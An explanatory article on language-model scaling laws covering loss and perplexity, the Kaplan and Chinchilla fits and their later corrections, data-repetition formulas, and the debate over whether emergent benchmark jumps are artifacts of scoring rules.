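# Smooth scaling laws and hard-to-measure capability gains in large language models

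## Two descriptions of how language models improve

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that predict text. When developers make a model larger and train it on more text, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve that a short formula can fit. Progress in its abilities looks less regular, because some seem to arrive suddenly and others grow by amounts so small that testers have trouble detecting them. Researchers disagree about whether one quantitative law can describe the growth of capability, meaning what a model can do on tasks people care about, or whether capability consists of many separate gains that no single quantity captures.

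The disagreement gained practical importance in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed prediction error in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common metric for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards. A regulator who trusted the metric could restrain the most powerful systems by setting a limit on it, but anyone who doubts that prediction error tracks capability will also doubt that such a limit would work.

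### How developers build and test a model

Software first splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For example, "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. Developers start with random weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network. The model predicts each token of a training text from the tokens before it, a program computes how far off the predictions were, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual text more probable. The developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, in the hope that the patterns the network learns will help it with text it has never seen. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model.

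A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks, so developers give it further training, called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some goal, such as a program that passes its tests. They then add a harness, software that gives the model memory and tools such as web search. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) suggests, as a rough division, that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it put the knowledge to use.

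All of this takes compute, which means both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. Researchers usually count the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A bigger model and a longer training text both raise the count, so compute often serves as shorthand for scale. This shorthand has become less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when a model is used, as it writes out intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

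Testers use benchmarks to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems scored by the share of final answers that are right. Researchers also call tasks such as arithmetic and coding "downstream tasks" because they test a model on them after training it on a different task, predicting text. Benchmark scores are sometimes a poor proxy for capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in the world.

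### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of prediction error is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

Suppose a model is given "The bus was late, so" and the text continues "she walked to church". The model assigns those four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1.

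| Actual next token | Probability | Minus natural log | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| walked | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.00 |
| to | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.32 |
| church | 0.1 | 2.303 | 3.32 |
| Sum | | 4.605 | 6.64 |

Dividing 4.605 by four gives a loss of 1.151. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.151, or 3.16. Roughly, the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 3.16 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

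The word "church" accounts for half of the total. If a better model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss would drop to 0.978. The loss would also drop to 0.978 if "church" stayed at 0.1 and "walked" rose from 0.25 to 0.5. The average doesn't show which prediction improved, and much of the dispute stems from this.

The last column of the table uses base-2 logarithms, which give the same quantity in bits. A token's value in bits is the least storage it needs if the reader has the same model, so the four tokens above need about 6.64 bits. A model that predicts better can therefore store a text in less space. As Greene explains, pretraining directly optimises a model to encode its data in as few bits as possible, which is why some researchers describe pretraining as training a compressor.

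A loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text the model was tested on. Researchers prefer held-out text, which is kept out of the training data so that the model cannot have memorised it. OpenAI's figures, for example, come from 13 base models and a held-out set drawn from the company's own code, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss per token also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. Longer tokens carry more information, so they can raise a model's loss per token even if it predicts the text no worse. One remedy, which Greene uses, is to divide the total bits by the size of the raw text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees two obvious problems with the metric: developers use different tokens and data, and it measures only pretraining, which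 in his view leaves out at least half the picture.

### One law or many gains

On the single-law view, one smooth quantity, usually loss, describes capability growth well enough to explain and forecast it. Pachocki holds that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. He grants that from a distance modern AI resembles ordinary software, with a different technique for each ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On this account, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Altman called the gains "continuous and predictable".

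The view is plausible. People who wrote the training text were adding, arguing and debugging as they wrote, and a network that predicts their text well must pick up some of whatever produced it. The view is also compatible with a network learning countless separate things. The molecules of a gas move in a disorderly way, yet the gas has a temperature and obeys a simple law. On this view, a model likewise has an overall level of capability, which benchmarks measure imprecisely.

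People who take the many-gains view think that averaging the loss over tokens discards the important information. A network learns different skills at different times, such as closing brackets, adding, and tracking who is speaking in a dialogue. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that this averaging obscures useful signal and that no simple family of curves can fit the full variety of tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss curve.

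The gains can also be hard to see. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and found that "everything is a little bit better", though not in ways that were trivial to point to. Simon Willison reproduced Karpathy's notes in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025). Karpathy's impression fits both descriptions, because a user would notice the same thing after many tiny improvements or after a modest rise in one underlying quantity.

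Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, rejects the premise that intelligence comes in amounts, which he argues nobody has justified. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is whatever the tests test. This is a fair warning about the word "intelligence", but a weaker objection to the narrower proposal that some number, whatever it is called, predicts how well a model will do particular jobs.

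Progress through "many small optimisations" can mean two things. The optimisations can be the pieces of knowledge and skill that a network picks up in training, which no engineer designs or lists. They can also be improvements that developers make to the way they build models, such as cleaner data, better settings, a new network design, or faster code for the chips. Microsoft AI (2026) calls its own process for making such improvements a "hill-climbing machine", and Raschka mentions unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix.

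Developers' improvements are also hard to measure, because the benefit of a change may depend on the scale at which they test it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A team that tested the idea only on small models could easily drop it.

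The two kinds of small gain are related. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that smooth scaling became visible only after engineers had dealt with a series of bottlenecks in data, infrastructure, training settings and numerical stability. If so, the smooth curve is partly a result of the developers' work. Still, evidence about one kind of gain is not evidence about the other. For example, a company could train a larger model without changing its methods, and the network could learn thousands of new pieces, while a single change by one engineer might make a network slightly better at everything.

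### Four claims that people run together

Someone who asserts that AI progress follows a scaling law may mean any of the following.

- The smooth-loss claim: loss falls predictably as model size, training data and compute grow. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the pattern as a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes of a plot are logarithmic.
- The smooth-ability claim: each particular ability, such as adding or translating, also grows gradually with scale. Its opponents point to emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones without warning.
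- The forecasting claim: a researcher who knows what loss a future model will reach can work out what the model will be able to do.
- The single-number claim: one score, whether loss or something else, is enough to describe how capable a model is.

A hypothetical example shows how little the smooth-loss claim guarantees. A firm called Alder trains three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and tests them on the same held-out text. In that text, one token in a thousand is the answer to an addition problem, and another one in a thousand is the Welsh translation of an English word. A rival firm, Birch, tests its own model on the same text.

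| Model | Compute (units) | Loss | Probability given to the right sum | Probability given to the right Welsh word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder small | 1 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Alder medium | 10 | 1.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Alder large | 100 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Birch large | 100 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Alder's loss falls by exactly a tenth at each step, following a perfect power law. Its models don't improve at addition in the first step, but improve sharply in the second. This cuts the loss on addition answers by 3.81, but those answers are so rare that the average loss falls by only 0.0038, about 2% of the total fall of 0.18. Small improvements on all the other tokens account for the rest, so the jump in addition isn't noticeable in the loss curve.

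Alder's engineers also could not have forecast from the loss whether the new model would be able to add. They could have predicted its loss of 1.62 exactly, but Birch's model has the same loss and cannot add. One of the large models can add and the other can translate. A single score, whether it ranks one above the other or rates them equal, would not show this difference, which a customer would care about most.

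The case is artificial, and real abilities may well rise together far more than these do. There are also other ways for some of the claims to be true while others are false. An ability might appear abruptly but predictably, at a loss value researchers had calculated in advance, much as water boils at a known temperature. Or every ability might improve smoothly but at its own rate, and a single score would still describe them badly.

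These claims therefore need different kinds of evidence. Fitting loss to model size and data tests only the smooth-loss claim, however close the fit. Benchmark results from models of many sizes bear on the smooth-ability claim, provided that the scoring rule does not itself create jumps. Mathematical models can show whether thousands of abrupt gains could add up to a smooth curve, and under what assumptions. Training experiments that track individual tokens and skills are needed to find out whether real networks work that way.

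The fairest way to test the forecasting claim is to fit a curve to small models, use it to predict a larger model's score, and then check the prediction. Researchers can test the single-number claim by combining many benchmarks into one general capability score and measuring how much of the variation in results it leaves unexplained. Studies of developers' improvements cover the second kind of small optimisation. They also affect how to read any curve plotted against compute, because the same compute produces a more capable model when methods improve.

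The loss curve that OpenAI published in November 2026 bears most directly on the question regulators care about, because it lets readers compare loss with capability in some of the strongest models. It is also the hardest evidence to interpret. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), restates a common objection to any cap on perplexity, which is that models held at the same perplexity will keep becoming more capable as post-training improves. When a company improves pretraining and post-training at the same time, readers can't tell from the fall in loss and the rise in capability how much of that rise came from the lower loss.

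## Fits of loss to model size and data

To measure a scaling law, researchers train many models that differ in size, in the amount of training text, or in both. They record each model's loss on held-out text and fit a simple formula to the results, usually a power law, L = a·x^(−b), where L is the loss and x is some measure of scale. On logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line, and the exponent b is its steepness. Researchers can fit this line to cheap training runs and extend it to predict the loss of an expensive one.

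### From Hestness to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu measured how error changed with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took samples of each training set that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model for each sample, and scored all the models on the same validation set. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents differed: about 0.31 for images, 0.30 for speech, 0.13 for translation and 0.0656 for language models that predict words. Theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.0656, halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text, compared with four times as much for an exponent of 0.5.

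The network's design hardly affected the exponent. Two quite different designs for predicting words gave exponents within 1% of each other. A better design or training algorithm lowered the whole line without changing its slope.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights). They found that loss followed separate power laws for model size, data and compute. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by 0.95. The network's proportions mattered little, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. They concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models, using about 5.5 times as many parameters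 but only 1.8 times as many tokens for a tenfold increase in compute.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of various sizes within it. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models could not represent enough of the patterns in the text and larger ones used up the budget before training on much text. All three methods indicated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests,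 which is stronger evidence than any close fit because the prediction came before the result.

### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs with this formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become. Hoffmann and colleagues equate it with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that even an ideal predictor would have. The middle term, A/N^α, is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last term, B/D^β, is the loss added by the finite amount of training data.

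For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the middle term is 0.083 and the last is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss is 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much compute. The predicted loss falls by 0.12, or about 6%, and perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1.

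A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 6%, but it lowers the excess over the floor E by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. The size of the improvement therefore depends on whether one subtracts E, a constant that nobody has observed. Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute has no floor and an exponent of 0.05, and it gives a 21% fall in loss for the same increase.

The formula also gives the best split of a fixed budget C. Substituting D = C/6N and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, so the two shrinking terms should be equal after each is multiplied by its exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If the exponents are equal, the ratio is the same at every budget. For Chinchilla, however, the published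 constants give 0.34 × 0.083 = 0.028 for the parameter term and 0.28 × 0.163 = 0.046 for the data term, which would mean that the model had far too little data. Yet the other two methods had given about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

### Corrections to the early fits

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the problem to two mistakes in the 2022 work. The fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13%. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a published figure by converting the colour of each dot into a loss. Their fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, with a best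 ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

Both columns rest on the same experiments. They nearly agree at Chinchilla's scale and then drift apart. In the second row, the 2022 constants predict a loss just below 1.82, the floor in the 2024 fit, so one version of the law predicts a loss that is impossible under the other. (The standard error on that floor is 0.03.)

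Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how fast the best model size N grows with compute C, expressed as the exponent a in N ∝ C^a. Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about 0.5. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used more than 900 training runs to trace the difference step by step. On a large set of web text, its reproduction of Kaplan's set-up gave an exponent of 0.84. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer lowered this to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, an initial period in which the training algorithm gradually increases the size of its adjustments, lowered it to 0.60. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the disagreement to the schedule by which those adjustments shrink later in training, but correcting that schedule only lowered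 the exponent to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings separately for each model size, without the corrected schedule, gave 0.50.

In the imitation of Kaplan's set-up, the power law fitted with an R² of 0.999, slightly better than the 0.997 of the final version. A close fit therefore did not show that the same exponent would hold in other set-ups.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a very small model. When Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan's study from the Chinchilla formula, counting parameters in the same way and using equally small models, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also showed that, with parameters counted this way, the relation at small scale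 is not a power law, although a short stretch of it looks like one. They found a smaller effect from training settings than Porian and colleagues did, but they tested this on models with fewer than 5 million parameters. Porian and colleagues tested models with up to 901 million, so their evidence on this point is better.

Even the corrected formula is an approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their data, so straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of the points gave different forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well but predicts less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grows.

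### One shape with many sets of constants

Some of the variation in the constants comes from units. Kaplan and colleagues note that their scale constants have no fundamental meaning because they depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

The fitted values also depend on the training text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and obtained a floor of about 1.87 and exponents of 0.353 for both size and data. They point out that for Gopher's compute budget the best size is 73 billion parameters on C4, against 40 billion on the web text that Hoffmann and colleagues mainly used. That comparison overstates the effect of the data, because the 40 billion figure comes from the faulty 2022 fit. When Hoffmann and colleagues applied one method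 to both C4 and computer code, the exponent for the best model size was 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code. The best split of a compute budget between size and data therefore seems to vary less with the text than the loss does. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from measurements of the corpus, such as how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer.

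The fitted values also depend on the training objective. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens in any order instead of predicting from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that they follow the same formula with similar exponents, but that the best split of a given compute budget uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's, with a correspondingly smaller model. Developers' improvements to their methods also shift the curve.

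The "single law" is therefore a family of curves with a common shape. A company has to refit the constants for its own data and methods, and an outsider cannot assume that two companies' curves have the same slope or level off at the same loss. This complicates Pachocki's proposal to compare developers by their loss.

### More general formulas

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes one formula for the whole family of scaling laws. Its inputs can include model size, the amount of data, training steps, the number of steps the model takes in use, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. On logarithmic axes, its graph consists of flat pieces joined by smooth bends, called breaks. Other terms let the formula describe performance that gets worse again, as happens when the learning rate is too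 high or when a model overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text.

Each break adds constants for its position, its sharpness and the change of slope along every input. With enough breaks, the formula can match almost any smooth surface, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues tested it on held-out runs. It predicted these better than the Chinchilla formula, Muennighoff's formula and three simplified versions of itself on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. On Hoffmann's own runs, its typical error in predicted loss was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla formula.

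They also found a limit to what the formula can predict. They trained a small network to tell whether 4 particular digits out of 40 include an odd number of ones. The network makes no visible progress for a few hundred training steps, and then its loss drops. The formula predicted the drop only when it was fitted to points close enough to it. The same was true in a simulation with no random noise, so repeating the early runs more often would not help. A formula of this kind can describe a sudden change, but it can't predict one from data collected well beforehand.

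The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token once, but compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly train for several epochs, or passes over the same data. Muennighoff and colleagues counted each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one, with the fraction decaying exponentially as the number of passes grows. Under their formula, further repetition can stop reducing the loss but cannot increase it.

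In practice, repeating data can do harm. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and found that loss eventually rose with repetition, sooner in larger models. They add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. The simplest version of the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. A fuller version, with exponents on these quantities, fit best. To test that version against other laws, they trained the model that was best according to each law for the same budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

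| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The penalty also depends on the training recipe. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero during training, and raising it to ten times the usual strength cut P by about 70%.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, object to the plus sign between the terms for size and data. Because each term stands alone, the Chinchilla formula implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a model of any size. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on four amounts of unique text and found that larger models gained more, presumably because small ones could not absorb the additional text. Their alternative ties the two together:

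L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how sharply the limiting factor switches from model size to data. When fitted to the three smaller amounts of text, the formulas predicted losses for the largest with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. However, the largest amount was only 400 million tokens, and Chinchilla was trained on 3,500 times as much text.

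Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly by training matching models on repeated and on fresh text. In a second epoch, each token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. They also found that, with model size, unique tokens and epochs all equal, going through one chunk of text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, compared with spreading the repeats out. A formula that uses only those three counts cannot account for this effect of order.

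### Where the curve ends and what the average hides

Within one training recipe, the fits are accurate enough for developers to plan expensive runs, and Chinchilla's success is real evidence for the claim that loss falls smoothly. The fits are much less reliable at the end of the curve, where error stops falling. Hestness and colleagues sketched this region but reached it only in toy problems. Every figure for the irreducible loss of real text is an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, while the best publicly released model it tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. As a check, the paper repeats its fits with the floor raised almost to 0.638.

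A lower floor can also be offset by a smaller exponent, because over a limited range a gentle curve approaching a low floor is hard to distinguish from a steep one approaching a high floor. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports that assuming a lower floor reduced every fitted exponent. The formula of Xu and colleagues has a floor of 0.306, less than a fifth of Hoffmann's. The two studies used different text, but the difference probably comes more from the difficulty of extrapolating so far down from losses above 3. The floor also depends on context, because the next token is less uncertain when a model sees more of the preceding text. The estimate of 0.593 applies to models that see 512 bytes at a time.

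Kaplan and colleagues' early scaling laws for compute and for data contradicted each other beyond about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, where the loss would be about 1.7. They conjectured that the curve would end there because models would have extracted all the reliable information in text, though they said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Two years later, Chinchilla was trained with about two-thirds of that compute. By then the estimate no longer had a basis, because the contradiction arose only if developers increased data much more slowly than model size.

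As with Alder and Birch, a fit of average loss leaves out what a model has learned. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", much as smooth economic growth gives no indication of the inventions behind it. For example, Xu and colleagues trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same text, but gave one of them additional practice on passages in which some tokens were masked. The average losses were 3.347 and 3.317, a difference of less than 1%. Yet on 6.6% of tokens, the model with the lower loss gave the correct token at least 2.7 times the probability that the other did, and on 5.4% of tokens the other model was ahead by at least as much. Nearly all of these differences, which affected about one token in eight, cancelled out in the average, though some of them may be the random variation that any two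 training runs would show.

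## Sudden jumps on benchmarks and the argument over metrics

Differences that cancel out in an average loss can be large on a particular test. In 2022, several research groups reported benchmarks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did far better. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results, because smaller models lack them. If they were right, the smooth-ability claim fails for these abilities, and a developer cannot tell from small models what a large one will do. A year later, three Stanford researchers replied that much of the suddenness came from how people had scored the answers.

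### The jumps reported in 2022

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers assembled, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* The tasks include arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Testers used few-shot prompting, putting a few solved examples before each question without training the model further.

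Three-digit addition is the best-known example of a sudden jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 models from 2020 got 1% of the sums right with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored around 25%, the level of guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

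Another test, Word in Context, requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was at fault, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change, an effect of scale that GPT-3's developers had not foreseen.

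Wei and a co-author sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They judged that scores had jumped on 67 tasks and risen smoothly on 58. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these patterns. Quanta Magazine, by contrast, described most tasks as improving smoothly. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* combines the 67 tasks that showed jumps with 51 MMLU subjects and some abilities from other papers. The sorting involved judgement. For example, BIG-bench's own numerical score identified a task about the periodic table as a breakthrough, but Wei and his co-author classified it as improving smoothly.

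The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 tasks, PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. If so, the threshold depends partly on how much developers have improved the data.

The argument over metrics concerns only the 2022 sense of "emergence", a sudden and unpredicted rise in a score. Physicists and philosophers use the word differently. George Henry Lewes introduced it in 1877, and the physicist Philip Anderson made the idea famous in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that nobody can work them out by simple extrapolation from a few particles. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025)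 counts a property as emergent if it allows a new, simpler description of a system, such as the pressure of a fluid in place of the motions of its molecules. By this standard, a leap in test scores does not establish emergence, since an ordinary computer program may also fail every test until a programmer adds the last loop. An ability that grew gradually could qualify if researchers found a simple mechanism inside the network that explained it.

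### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start by supposing that the loss on a task's answers falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of the right token, p, then rises smoothly as well. Now suppose that a benchmark gives a point only if all K tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then:

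exact-match score = p^K

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these scores.

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 corrects three tokens per answer and adds 11 points to the score, while going from 0.80 to 0.90 corrects only one more token and adds 24. The middle column shows steady progress from the start, but someone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

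The number of questions matters too. A model in the top row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will probably score zero on a 200-question test and look incapable.

Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way. They usually give a point only if the model puts its highest probability on the right option. If there are two options and the probability of the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51 as models grow, the first two models score zero and the third scores one. The Brier score changes more gradually. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, so in this example it falls from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24.

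To show that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the count stayed low and then rose sharply. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly.

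These experiments show that the effect is possible, but whether it explains the language results depends on the opening assumption. Schaeffer and colleagues support that assumption with scaling laws, but these describe the average loss over all text. The loss on one task's answers could behave differently, as it did for addition in the Alder example.

Under the formula, minus the logarithm of the exact-match score is the total loss on the answer. For GPT-3 on three-digit addition, this loss fell from 2.53 at 13 billion parameters to 0.22 at 175 billion, an elevenfold drop. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the same increase in size reduces the average loss on text by less than a fifth. The scoring rule can explain why the curve looked flat and then steep, but not why GPT-3 improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

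### Partial credit in arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the assumption on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. They gave the problems to four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and scored the same outputs in two ways. When they required the whole answer to be right, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. Performance improved steadily with model size when they used token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer.

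This supports their case, though four models cannot show much about the shape of a curve, especially with a 26-fold gap between the last two. Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures skill at arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000.

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, raises a more basic objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He grants that a smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the exact-match score, but when he wrote, apparently in 2023, he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

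His first point is true, but it doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because a tool that improves at a steady rate may still become useful quite suddenly. The objection about prediction is more serious. If nobody can convert a smooth curve into a success rate, developers can't use it to predict what the next model will be able to do.

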